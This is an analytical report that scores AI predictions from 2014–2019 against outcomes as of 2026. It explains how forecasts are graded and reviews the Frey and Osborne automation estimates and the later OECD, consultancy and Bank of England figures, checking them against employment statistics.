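# How the AI predictions of 2014 to 2019 turned out: jobs, self-driving cars and social robots

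## The predictions and how they are scored

Between 2014 and 2019, consultancies, insurers, company executives and futurists made many public predictions about artificial intelligence. They named the year by which software would replace some share of the workforce, the year in which a carmaker would sell a car that needed no driver, or the year by which robots would be common in homes. Most of those years have passed, so we can compare the predictions with what had happened by late 2026.

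The predictions followed a run of technical surprises. In 2012 a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a yearly contest in recognising objects in photographs. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights, and "deep learning" means training networks with many layers. The Toronto network's five best guesses missed the right label on about 15% of the images, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Other events reached a wider public. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, using different methods. Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Google had been testing self-driving cars since 2009, and in 2014 the Japanese group SoftBank unveiled Pepper, a social robot, which is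 a robot sold mainly to talk with, accompany or care for people.

The argument about jobs began with a 2013 estimate by two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. A year later Gartner, a firm that sells research and advice to IT buyers, cited it in its *Top 10 Strategic Predictions for 2015 and Beyond*.

Everyone who made these predictions had something to sell. Consultancies sold forecasts and the advice that went with them, and Gartner (2014) announced its list for 2015 at its own conference in Orlando. The sociologists Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, followed Gartner's work over several years and found that the care it took varied a great deal. Its analysts defended their rankings of software suppliers, where a bad placing could cost a supplier sales. They were much more relaxed about broad visions of the future, and a failed vision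 seemed to do the firm little harm. Insurers earned premiums by covering human drivers' accidents, so they had a direct interest in when those accidents would stop. Executives had cars, robots and shares to sell, and futurists had books and lectures. The software engineer Dan Luu checked the records of well-known futurists and found that the poor predictors tended to use a few past successes to sell their next predictions.

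Few of these people therefore stood to lose much if their predictions were wrong, though that doesn't make the predictions wrong. Many of the old forecasting exercises that Muehlhauser (2019) examined in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* seem to have had no plan for checking the results. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is an exception. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019), he began publicly grading his own dated predictions each year.

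### Which claims qualify

A dated prediction is a public claim that something checkable will be true by a stated date. Greenberg and M., in *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, point out that a claim with no deadline can never be false, only true or not true yet, so including such claims biases the sample. They counted only predictions whose deadlines had passed, and they excluded any that were trivial or that Musk could make true just by deciding to, such as a promise that Tesla would make an announcement on Thursday.

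The tables in the following sections keep those conditions, with two changes. Greenberg and M. accepted implied deadlines, such as a 2012 remark that China could not hide its property crisis "for much longer", but the tables include only predictions that give a year or a span that yields one, such as "within five years". The tables also include predictions whose date is still to come, with a separate grade that is not counted in the totals. Company launch dates qualify even though a company sets its own schedule, because it cannot decide whether the product will work by then.

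To be scored, a forecast needs a clear claim as well as a date. Muehlhauser contrasts a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would be 380 parts per million by 2000, which can be checked, with a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The second can't be scored because nobody can tell how accurate the forecasts had to be to count as reliable. Even a precise claim can be impossible to score when the data are missing. The researchers who checked a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 had two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

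### "Will" against "could", "up to" and "at risk"

Many of the best-known figures from these years were stated with "could", "up to" or "at risk" rather than "will", which makes them hard to prove wrong. A claim that AI *could* replace 30% of jobs by 2030 would look prescient if AI replaced 30%, but it would still stand if AI replaced 2%. A claim of *up to* 30% is wrong only if the share exceeds 30%, so no outcome can show that it was too high. Jobs *at risk* are jobs whose tasks a study judges technically possible to automate, so the estimate would stand even if no employer ever automated one of them.

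An at-risk estimate is a claim about technology, so one can test it by checking whether machines now do the tasks in question, but not by counting jobs. Most readers nonetheless took it as a claim about the number of jobs.

When a forecast gives no probability, readers supply their own, and these vary widely. *Superforecasting*, a 2015 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, says that a military adviser in 1961 gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a "fair chance". According to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, when the firm Good Judgment asked people to turn that phrase into a number, the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, thinks that prominent pundits have learned to exploit this. They describe something vivid, so they seem to be taking a risk, but they leave out the time frame or the likelihood,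 so the prediction can't be scored. Tetlock grants that this may be rational for someone who expects to be surprised and wants to keep an audience.

This report grades claims that use "could", "up to" or "at risk" as "too vague to score". Following Muehlhauser, it makes an exception when every reasonable reading of a loose claim gives the same verdict, and the claim then gets that verdict. When a publication offers a range of scenarios, the middle figure counts as a prediction only if the publisher calls it the expected case.

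### Writing the test

A resolution rule is a test, written down before looking at the outcome, that decides whether a prediction came true. Writing a clear one can be hard. In 2016 two people bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts that near the deadline it was unclear what "regularly" and "restaurant" covered, and the two sides needed an arbiter.

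Metaculus, a site where the public forecasts future events, gives the standard advice in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*. Question writers should define every term, name the source that will settle the matter, decide borderline cases in advance, and say what happens if the source stops publishing. The guidelines also include the clairvoyance test, taken from Tetlock, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitely whether the event had happened. "Will the US lose its first place in the IMF's yearly GDP ranking before 2050?" passes this test, but "Will the US decline as a world power?" does not.

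A typical prediction of the period was that "self-driving cars will be on the road by 2020". Cars with self-driving software and a human minder were on public roads well before 2015, so on one reading the prediction was already true when someone made it. On another reading, it requires a car that a private buyer can own and sleep in while it drives. A usable scoring rule needs a more precise question: by 31 December 2020, can a member of the public buy, or pay to ride in, a car that drives with no human ready to take over, and where? FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* makes the same point about a current question, whether the robotaxi company Waymo will "expand" to London. A press release, a testing permit and a paying passenger could each count as expansion, and they arrive months apart.

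Much of this trouble comes from mixing two kinds of forecast. A capability forecast is about what a system will be able to do in a test or demonstration, and a deployment forecast is about how widely people will use, buy or rely on a technology. "A car will cross the United States without a human touching the controls" is a capability forecast, and "ten million driverless cars will be in use" is a deployment forecast. One successful drive is enough to confirm the first, while the second also requires factories, a price people will pay, permission from regulators, insurance, and customers who want the cars.

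A technology can be capable of a task years before most people use it for that task. Video software was good enough for most office meetings years before 2020, but most offices kept meeting in person until the pandemic, rather than a technical advance, changed their habits. A prediction about the software's capability would have come true a decade before one about its use, so each resolution rule specifies whether it tests capability or deployment. Where a prediction's wording allows either reading, the choice usually depends on whom the forecaster was addressing. For example, a warning to taxi drivers about their jobs is a claim about deployment.

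### Grades, slip and outcome ratio

Each prediction gets one of five grades.

| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Met | The rule's condition held by the stated date |
| Met late | The condition came to hold after the date, but by late 2026 |
| Missed | The date has passed and the condition has not held |
| Not yet due | The date lies after late 2026 |
| Too vague to score | No fair rule exists, or fair rules disagree |

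The hit rate is the share of scorable predictions (met, met late or missed) that came true by their date. A prediction that was met late therefore counts the same as a miss in the hit rate. The two are still worth separating, because a forecaster who was two years too early was more useful than one who predicted something that never happened.

Two measures show how far off a prediction was. Slip is the number of years from the promised date to the date the event happened, or to the present if it has not happened. The outcome ratio is the actual figure divided by the forecast figure, so a ratio of 1 means the forecast was exact and a ratio below 1 means it was too high.

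The carbon dioxide forecast shows how the grade and the outcome ratio can differ. It put the concentration in 2000 at 380 parts per million. The actual concentration was about 370, and it reached 380 around 2005. The grade is "met late", with a slip of about five years, which looks poor, but the outcome ratio is 370/380, or 0.97, which looks excellent. That ratio overstates the forecast's accuracy, because most of the carbon dioxide was already in the air when the forecaster wrote. The level in 1972 was about 327, so the forecast rise was 53 and the actual rise 43, a ratio of 0.8. The tables use whichever figure the forecaster published, the total or the change, so that a scorer can't improve or worsen the result by choosing between them.

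Numerical predictions also need a rule for how close the outcome must be. If the forecaster wrote "at least", "more than" or "will reach", the outcome has to reach the stated number. A plain estimate, such as a market worth $10 billion in 2020, counts as met when the outcome ratio is between 0.8 and 1.25. This range is a convention, and a narrower one would turn some hits into misses, but it would make no difference for a forecast that was wrong by a factor of ten.

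### Calibration and the Brier score

Hit rates don't account for how confident a forecaster was. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they gave each prediction a 50% chance, and badly if they gave each one 90%. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. Things called 80% likely should happen about 80% of the time. One prediction cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* describes a journalist who declared a forecast wrong because it put a law's chance of surviving in court at 25% and the law survived. That result didn't show the forecast was wrong, since events with a 25% chance should happen about one time in four.

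The usual summary measure is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who proposed it for rain forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not:

$$B = \frac{(f_1 - o_1)^2 + (f_2 - o_2)^2 + \dots + (f_N - o_N)^2}{N}$$

Here *B* is the score, *N* is the number of predictions, *f* is the probability given and *o* is the outcome. Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and 1 is the score of someone who was certain every time and wrong every time. The original version, from Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), adds the error on "rain" to the error on "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows that, for yes-or-no questions, the original score is always double the simpler one, so scores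 from different places may not be directly comparable.

Suppose a consultancy states ten predictions as fact, a scorer treats each as 80% confident, and two come true. Each hit is off by 0.2, which squares to 0.04, and each miss is off by 0.8, which squares to 0.64. The Brier score is the average of the ten squares, 0.52. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25 however many came true, and someone who said 20% every time would have scored 0.16.

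No single repeated probability could score better here than the 0.16 from always saying 20%, because 20% of the predictions came true. Brier proved the general result and cautioned that a forecaster does not know this rate in advance. If a forecaster gives every prediction the probability *f* and a share *p* of them come true, the score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). In the example, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16, and always saying 80% adds (0.8 − 0.2)², or 0.36.

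The 80% is the scorer's assumption, since almost none of these forecasters gave a probability. Greenberg and M. argue that anyone who says in good faith, and without caveats, that something will happen must think it more likely than not, but that only supports a probability above 50%. Gartner's older research notes give a rough idea of how confident the firm was when it made a prediction. Gartner (2005) gave two predictions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, and Gartner's *DBMS Spending and Deployment Trends* (2006) gave one 0.8. Gartner's 2014 list has no such numbers, only advice to give predictions with longer time horizons a lower probability. Since 80% is the highest of these older probabilities, a reader may reasonably think it too high.

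The table below shows how much the score depends on this choice. The middle column gives the score for the same ten predictions, and the right-hand column gives the share that would have to come true for the source to score better than it would by giving every prediction a 50% chance.

| Assumed confidence | Score when 2 of 10 come true | Needed to beat 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | cannot beat it |
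| 60% | 0.32 | more than 55% true |
| 80% | 0.52 | more than 65% true |
| 90% | 0.65 | more than 70% true |

To beat a coin, a source's share of hits must be above the midpoint between 50% and the assumed confidence. A source with two hits in ten therefore does worse than a coin at every assumed confidence above 50%, and the assumption affects only how much worse. A source with six hits in ten beats the coin at an assumed confidence of 60%, where it needs more than 55%, but loses at 80%, where it needs more than 65%.

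Elon Musk is a useful case because he gave a probability. In 2024 he wrote that the dates in such predictions are meant as even bets, with half coming early and half late. Greenberg and M. found 43 of his predictions whose dates had passed, and 7 of them, about 16%, came true on time. At Musk's stated 50%, the Brier score is 0.25, but a constant 50% forecast always scores 0.25, so the score doesn't show the gap between 16% and 50%. Under the 80% assumption, the score would be 0.54. This report therefore gives the hit rate first and uses the Brier score as a supplement.

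Scores of this kind don't adjust for how hard the predictions were. Greenberg and M. compare this to archery, where hitting the target with 16% of shots is terrible from ten feet but might be superb from a galloping horse. Muehlhauser would like to compare each old forecast with a naive method, such as extending the existing trend, but the information needed is often missing. Comparing forecasts with coin flips is a crude substitute, and it is an easy test for predictions of dramatic change, because always betting that nothing dramatic would happen by the date would usually beat a coin.

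### Headlines and hindsight

Nearly every list of old predictions is selective. Muehlhauser notes that people who think long-range forecasting is hopeless list some famous failures, while people who think it works list some successes, and neither list is strong evidence.

AI predictions were selected in stages. Gartner's analysts submitted more than 160 candidates for the 2015 list, and the firm chose ten by criteria that included "audience appeal". Reporters then made their own choices. Channel Daily News (2014) said the headline grabber of that year's conference was the claim that one in three jobs would be "converted to software, robots and smart machines". That claim was not among the ten, but came from a speech by Gartner's head of research, Peter Sondergaard. Channel Daily News printed the deadline as 2015 instead of 2025. Reason's *Robots To Steal One-In-Three Human Jobs by 2025* quoted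 the sentence correctly, but "steal" in the title is much more definite than "converted", which might mean that a job changes and the worker stays.

Selective reporting can make a forecaster's record look much worse than it is. Suppose a firm publishes ten modest predictions, of which eight come true, and ten bold ones, of which one does. Its real hit rate is 9 in 20, or 45%. If newspapers repeat eight of the bold predictions and two of the modest ones, a list built from the cuttings will have, on average, a hit rate of 24%. The bias can also run the other way, as when forecasters advertise their successes and leave out the rest. Greenberg and M. worried that journalists might report only Musk's misses, so they searched in three different ways and published a preliminary version so that readers could send in predictions they had missed. Thousands of people saw it, and the result barely changed.

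The remedy is to grade whole lists wherever a forecaster published one. Gartner's yearly lists are suitable because no newspaper or later critic picked the items, so the dull ones are included. Lists like Brooks's are also suitable, as are surveys in which many people answered the same fixed questions. No such list exists for launch dates or market forecasts, so those tables contain the claims that people noticed. Their hit rates probably underestimate the rate for everything that carmakers or consultancies predicted, and they should not be compared directly with the rate from a complete list.

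The other fault is that scorers choose their definitions when they already know the outcomes. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur, credited the futurist Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy on 147 predictions, counting 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by a year or two. Luu went through the same list and got 7%. Without the 12 late predictions, Diamandis's figure would still be 78%, so lateness explains little of the gap. The rest comes from how the scorers interpreted the predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil* notes that graders may split the same paragraph into different numbers of predictions, and may disagree over whether "X is Y" means that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once.

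Forecasters also sometimes loosen the test when they review their own predictions. Pollock and Williams describe a conference talk, which one of them attended, where a Gartner analyst went back over old slides in front of more than 200 people. A 1996 slide had predicted that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. The analyst asked who thought it had come true, and very few hands went up. The analyst then asked how many campuses had plenty of partly online courses, and a few more hands went up. "Part of it is coming there," the analyst said, and moved to the next slide.

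Anyone scoring these predictions in 2026 already knows roughly how things went, so no scoring rule written now is fully blind. The best available substitute is to judge each prediction by what its wording meant when it was written, and to take the outcome from official statistics or a company's own dated announcement. If two fair readings give different verdicts, the grade is "too vague to score". A source that is vague enough will therefore have few recorded misses, so the number of vague claims matters as much as the hit rate. The outcome column in each table gives the actual figure or date next to the grade, so readers who prefer a kinder or harsher rule can change the verdict.

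## Estimates of how many jobs could be automated

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, the most quoted number in the debate about AI and work. Most at-risk estimates over the next six years either reused the paper's numbers or tried to correct them. Hardly any of these estimates can be judged right or wrong, but if the risk scores carry information, occupations with high scores should have fared worse than those with low scores, which can be checked against official statistics.

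### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Economists had generally assumed that computers could take over only routine tasks, which a programmer can write down as rules. Frey, an economist, and Osborne, who works on machine learning, argued that learning from large amounts of data had removed this limit. They thought a computer could now do almost any task that didn't run into one of three "engineering bottlenecks": perception and manipulation (such as handling irregular objects in a cluttered room), creative intelligence, and social intelligence (negotiating, persuading, caring for someone). In their account, an occupation's risk depends on how much of these three it requires.

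They measured that with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that rates occupations on standard scales. Matching it to official job counts gave them 702 occupations covering 138 million jobs, about 97% of the US total.

Frey and Osborne, together with a group of machine-learning researchers, first used their own judgment to label 70 occupations. They read each job's description and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the work, given enough data. They answered yes only if they thought a machine could do every task in the job, and they labelled only the occupations they felt most sure about. They judged that 37 could be automated, including cashiers, taxi drivers, paralegals and accountants, and that 33 could not, including physicians, clergy and waiters.

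Next they described every occupation by nine O\*NET ratings that represent the bottlenecks to automation. Three cover perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces), two cover creativity (originality, knowledge of fine arts), and four cover social skill (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others). Most of these ratings come with concrete examples. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates at speed is medium, and open-heart surgery is high.

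A classifier, which is a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples, then looked for a pattern linking the nine ratings to the 70 labels. It gives each occupation a score *f* and converts the score into a probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

Frey and Osborne ran the trained classifier on all 702 occupations, including the 70 they had labelled by hand. A score of 0 becomes a probability of 50%, and a score of 0.85 becomes 70%.

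To check the classifier, they hid half of the labels, trained it on the other half, and repeated this for 100 random splits. It scored 0.894 on average, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This means that if you pick one "yes" occupation and one "no" occupation at random, it ranks the "yes" higher about nine times in ten. The score is good, but it only measures agreement with the same experts' opinions, so it shows that they labelled consistently without showing that they were right about what machines could do.

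The last step classed occupations with a probability above 0.7 as "high risk", those below 0.3 as "low risk" and the rest as medium. The high-risk occupations accounted for 47% of jobs, the medium-risk ones for 19% and the low-risk ones for 33%.

Frey and Osborne's headline estimate depends on several of their choices. They treated their own labels as possibly mistaken and let the classifier's results replace them. Seven of the 37 occupations they had labelled automatable ended up below 0.7, the cut-off for high risk, and two of the 33 they had labelled safe, hunters and waiters, ended up above it. Waiters, at 0.94, make up about 1.6% of US jobs. The choice of cut-off matters more. Maids (0.69), janitors (0.66) and stock clerks (0.64) fall just below 0.7, and together they held about 4% of US jobs in 2008. A cut-off of 0.6 would have raised the estimate above 50%.

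Roughly a fifth of the 47% depends on the scores of four very large occupations. Retail salespeople, fast-food workers, cashiers and general office clerks all score above 0.9, and together they held about 9% of US jobs in 2019.

### Scoring jobs instead of occupations

Frey and Osborne's method gives everyone in an occupation the same risk, so it counts either all of the roughly four million retail salespeople as at high risk or none of them. But people with the same job title do different work. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, a 2016 paper by Melanie Arntz and colleagues for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, allowed for these differences. It estimated that an average of 9% of jobs across 21 countries were at high risk, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

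The estimate that people kept citing was 14% of jobs, from Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), *Automation, skills use and training*. They used data from 32 countries in the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, in which workers are interviewed about what they do. Slides by Quintini (2019), with the same title, describe the method. Nedelkoska and Quintini matched the occupations Frey and Osborne had assessed to those in the Canadian part of the survey, which classifies occupations in enough detail to do this. They then chose survey questions that resembled Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks to automation, estimated how the answers related to the risk of automation, and applied the result to individual workers in the other countries.

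About 14% of jobs had an estimated probability of automation above 70%, equivalent to more than 66 million workers according to IZA World of Labor (2018). Another 32% had a probability between 50% and 70%.

An invented example shows why the share falls. Suppose 100 shop assistants have an average risk of 0.75. Sixty of them mostly work the till and have a risk of 0.85, while forty also train staff and deal with suppliers and have a risk of 0.60. All 100 are above the 0.7 threshold if the occupation is scored as a whole, but only 60 are if each job is scored separately. Scoring jobs separately can also raise the share, since an occupation with an average of 0.6 will contain some jobs above 0.7. In practice, the job-level scores clustered in the middle of the range. Even among food preparation assistants, the riskiest group in the OECD's list, only half of the jobs were above the threshold.

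The OECD's two bands add up to 46%, close to Frey and Osborne's 47%. However, the OECD total includes all jobs with more than a 50% probability of automation, while Frey and Osborne counted only those above 70%. Much of the gap between their 47% and the OECD's 14% still depends on where the cutoff is set, because many jobs have probabilities close to it.

The share also varies widely around 14%, from 6.5% in Norway to 34.6% in Slovakia. Quintini compared each country with Canada and found that about 30% of the difference came from the mix of industries and the rest from people in the same industry doing different tasks.

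The OECD's 14% is a better estimate than the 47% because it drops a false assumption. But Nedelkoska and Quintini built on the 2013 expert assessment, so if the experts in Oxford were wrong about what machines could do, the 14% is wrong too.

### The versions that spread

Four other estimates reached large audiences in these years. In 2014 the consultancy Deloitte, working with Frey and Osborne, applied their approach to the UK and estimated that 35% of jobs were at high risk of automation over the next ten to twenty years.

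In November 2015 Andrew Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, told Britain's Trades Union Congress that automation could put up to 15 million UK jobs at risk. That was nearly half of all jobs in the country, compared with a third in Deloitte's estimate. Much of the gap comes from how the two totals were calculated. Deloitte counted the jobs in occupations whose probability of automation was above a cut-off, while Haldane multiplied each occupation's probability by the number of people in it and added the results. If 35 of 100 jobs have a probability of 0.9, 30 have 0.5 and 35 have 0.1, Deloitte's method counts only the first 35 as at risk, while Haldane's gives 31.5 + 15 + 3.5 = 50. Haldane's method uses more of the information, but it only makes sense if the probabilities are accurate, and nobody has checked whether 70% of the occupations scored 0.7 turn out to be automatable.

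The McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, assessed activities instead of jobs. In January 2017 it estimated that existing technology could automate about half of the activities people are paid to do, but fewer than 5% of occupations completely. The second figure is a useful corrective to Frey and Osborne's 47%, because their experts were supposed to label an occupation automatable only if every task in it could be automated. The two estimates differ by a factor of nine despite using much the same standard, though McKinsey counted occupations and Frey and Osborne counted jobs.

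PwC, another consultancy, was the only one of the four to give a figure for the near future. In 2018 it used survey data on more than 200,000 workers in 29 countries to describe three waves of automation. An "algorithm wave" would put about 3% of jobs at high risk by the early 2020s, as software took over simple calculation and the analysis of structured data. An "augmentation wave" would raise the share to about 20% by the late 2020s, and an "autonomy wave" would raise it to about 30% by the mid-2030s.

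PwC's first wave is the only claim in this group whose date has clearly passed, but its grade is "too vague to score". If "at high risk" means that software was able to do the work of 3% of jobs by about 2023, the claim is probably true, and 3% may well be too low. If it means that employers had removed 3% of jobs by then, the claim can't be checked, because no official statistics count jobs lost to software.

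The wording grew stronger as people repeated the estimates. Nedelkoska and Quintini's paper, dated 8 March 2018, was about the risk of automation. The OECD's *Policy Brief on the Future of Work* (2018), published the same month, had a heading that one in seven jobs "may be lost to automation". By 3 April a trade site had published an article titled *OECD says automation will end 14 per cent of jobs* (Robotics and Automation News, 2018), though its first sentence described those jobs only as affected by automation. Academics also used stronger wording. Koster and Brunori, who study training and automation, list Frey and Osborne among the writers who "predict major job losses".

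### What did 47% mean?

In a 2022 article, Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics treated the 47% as a forecast that total employment would fall by 47% over 20 years. He calculated that employment would have to shrink by about 27% a decade, since 0.73 × 0.73 is 0.53. Between 1999 and 2018, only about 15% of occupations, which held 9% of jobs, shrank by even 25% a decade.

Frey and Osborne rejected this reading in a 2018 note for the Oxford Martin School, their institute. They said they had estimated how exposed existing jobs were to automation, without setting a timetable or counting the new jobs that would appear. The 2013 paper supports them on the number of jobs. "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," they wrote, and they listed what they had left out: wages, the price of equipment, regulation, public resistance, and jobs that change without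 disappearing.

But Frey and Osborne also wrote sentences that sound like forecasts. They wrote that high-risk jobs could be automated over "perhaps a decade or two". They suggested reading the probability scale as a rough timeline, on which high-scoring occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". They also argued that truck driving and legal writing would soon be automated. Handel was wrong to call the 47% a forecast of decline, but I think the mistake was easy to make because the paper surrounds a feasibility estimate with predictions of replacement.

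Frey and Osborne's 47% looks too high for the first decade, judged by what machines could do. Their experts had counted an occupation as automatable only if machines could do all of its tasks. The OECD's follow-up, *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* (2022), found that technology could readily automate only 18% to 27% of the skills and abilities needed in the riskiest occupations. But the OECD published its study two weeks after ChatGPT came out, so the share is surely higher now.

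The same study found that AI could already automate several high-level cognitive skills that Frey and Osborne had expected to stay out of reach for decades. They had given software developers and writers a 4% probability of automation, mathematicians 5% and graphic designers 8%. Language and image models have since advanced fastest in these kinds of work. Frey and Osborne accepted much of this in a 2023 reappraisal, concluding that generative AI had weakened the creative bottleneck, and the social bottleneck in remote interactions, but that work that depends on meeting in person remained hard to automate.

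### Did the riskier occupations do worse?

An estimate can be wrong about how many jobs will be automated and still rank occupations correctly by risk. The broadest check of the ranking is the OECD paper *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*. Georgieff and Milanez used risk scores based on the Survey of Adult Skills and tracked employment in 38 broad occupations across 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6% in the riskier half of the occupations and by 18% in the safer half.

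The OECD's 2021 brief on the study calls the scores "good predictors" of employment growth. Of the six occupations the brief lists as shrinking, five were in the riskier half: clerical support workers, craft and printing workers, skilled farm workers, metal and machinery workers, and forestry and fishing workers. The sixth, sales workers, was just outside it. Job stability also fell more in risky occupations. For every ten points of extra risk, age-adjusted time with an employer dropped by the equivalent of about a month over the seven years.

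There are two reasons for caution. The averages are unweighted, so an occupation with few workers counts as much as one with millions. Also, food preparation assistants, the occupation at highest risk of automation, had the second-fastest growth of the 38 occupations, behind computing professionals.

Handel collected the occupations that four well-known works had used as examples of jobs under threat: Frey and Osborne's paper, a McKinsey report, a book by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, and one by Martin Ford. These 27 occupations made up about a fifth of all US jobs. Employment in them grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than the 6.6% for all jobs.

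Handel also split the list by the kind of technology involved. Ten occupations, such as truck drivers, cleaners and translators, had been largely untouched by earlier computing, so any decline would have pointed to robots and AI. Instead, they grew by 13.9% over the decade, twice the average rate. The other 17, such as cashiers, loan officers and programmers, had already been affected by older software and the internet, and they grew by only 2.7%.

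The individual cases show how loosely the scores tracked events. The table sets Frey and Osborne's probabilities beside the changes in Handel's data.

| Occupation | Probability (2013) | Change in jobs, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −50.9% |
| Tax preparers | 0.99 | −9.7% |
| Cashiers | 0.97 | +2.8% |
| Paralegals | 0.94 | +13.7% |
| Fast-food and counter workers | 0.92 | +29.7% |
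| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | +8.9% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | +32.0% |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | −41.3% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | +49.4% |
| Reporters and news analysts | about 0.1 | −28.3% |

Figures for both years exist for 26 of the 27 occupations. The 14 with a probability above 0.7 grew by about 9% in total and the other 12 by about 6%, the opposite of what the scores imply. This is weak evidence, because fast-food workers and freight labourers accounted for nine-tenths of the first group's growth. The sample is also skewed, since the four works named these occupations because they seemed threatened.

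A score can look correct even when automation was not the main cause of the job losses. Telemarketers had the highest probability of automation of all 702 occupations, and their number halved. The bureau's researchers attributed the decline mostly to "do not call" registers and caller ID, which let people avoid the calls.

The ranking does better for the occupations that lost the most jobs. Nine of the top ten on Handel's list for 1999 to 2018 have a probability above 0.7, compared with just under half of all occupations. The nine include data entry keyers, typists, switchboard operators and file clerks. The exception is programmers, whose decline the bureau attributes mainly to work moving abroad. But most of these occupations were already shrinking when Frey and Osborne wrote, so the scores partly describe declines already under way.

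A more recent test uses unemployment instead of job counts. In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025), Morgan Frank, Yong-Yeol Ahn and Esteban Moro compared several published measures of exposure with records from US state unemployment offices for 2010 to 2020. The measures predicted unemployment poorly on their own but quite well when combined, which suggests that each captures a different part of the risk. This fits the mixed results above. A single score such as Frey and Osborne's contains some information about which workers are vulnerable, but too little to predict what will happen to a particular paralegal or truck driver.

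### Did the number of jobs fall?

Total employment rose in all 21 countries that Georgieff and Milanez studied. The average rise was 8.4% when occupations were weighted by size, and the range was from 3.3% in Finland to 23.5% in Ireland. Part of this was recovery from the 2008 financial crisis. But employment did not grow more slowly in countries with more jobs at risk of automation in 2012, or in countries that installed more industrial robots. Productivity grew somewhat faster in the countries with more jobs at risk, and the OECD's explanation is that automation lowered prices, which raised demand and so employment.

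The employment rate of people with little education held up, even though 74% of them worked in the half of occupations at greater risk of automation in 2012, against 13% of the highly educated. This was mostly because their share of the working-age population fell by about four percentage points. The remaining low-educated workers became more concentrated in the riskiest occupations.

In Handel's US figures, 81 occupations lost more than 45% of their jobs between 1999 and 2018, about the decline that the 47% estimate is popularly taken to predict for the whole economy. Together they lost 4.4 million jobs, only 3.8% of all US jobs in 1999. The economy as a whole gained more than 19 million jobs over the same period.

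Handel offers several reasons why the technical ability to automate work leads to relatively few lost jobs. Demand can grow faster than machines save labour, as in warehouses, which added workers because of online shopping even as robots spread. Jobs also contain more kinds of work than outsiders notice. One study that Handel cites found that lawyers spend only about 4% of their billed hours reviewing documents, the task most open to automation. Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002, yet the number of maids and housekeepers fell by just 0.3% between 2008 and 2018.

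The bureau's own trend-based projections are a useful comparison because they were forecasts for a specific year. In 2009 the bureau projected that employment in the threatened occupations on Handel's list would grow by 7.8% by 2018, and it grew by 7.5%. The projection for all jobs was much less accurate, at 10.1% against an actual 6.6%. Projections for single occupations could also be far off. The bureau expected the number of programmers to fall by 3%, but it fell by 41%.

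Both checks end before the pandemic and ChatGPT, so they cover only the first part of Frey and Osborne's "decade or two". In those years, the ranking was partly right and there was no net loss of jobs.

| Source | Date made | Claim | Date due | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 2013 | 47% of US jobs at high risk | "Perhaps a decade or two" (2023–33) | US jobs up 6.6%, 2008–18 | Too vague to score |
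| Deloitte | 2014 | 35% of UK jobs at high risk | 2024–34 | UK employment up, 2012–19 | Too vague to score |
| Haldane | 2015 | Up to 15 million UK jobs at risk | None | UK employment up, 2012–19 | Too vague to score |
| *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* | 2016 | 9% of jobs in 21 countries automatable | None | No count of automatable jobs to compare | Too vague to score |
| McKinsey Global Institute | 2017 | Under 5% of occupations fully automatable | None | No count of automatable occupations to compare | Too vague to score |
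| PwC, first wave | 2018 | About 3% of jobs at high risk | Early 2020s | No official count of jobs lost to software | Too vague to score |
| PwC, second wave | 2018 | About 20% of jobs at high risk | Late 2020s | Date still to come | Too vague to score |
| PwC, third wave | 2018 | About 30% of jobs at high risk | Mid-2030s | Date still to come | Too vague to score |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini | 2018 | 14% of jobs in 32 countries at high risk | None | Jobs up 8.4% on average in 21 countries, 2012–19 | Too vague to score |

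## Predictions of jobs lost and created by a set year

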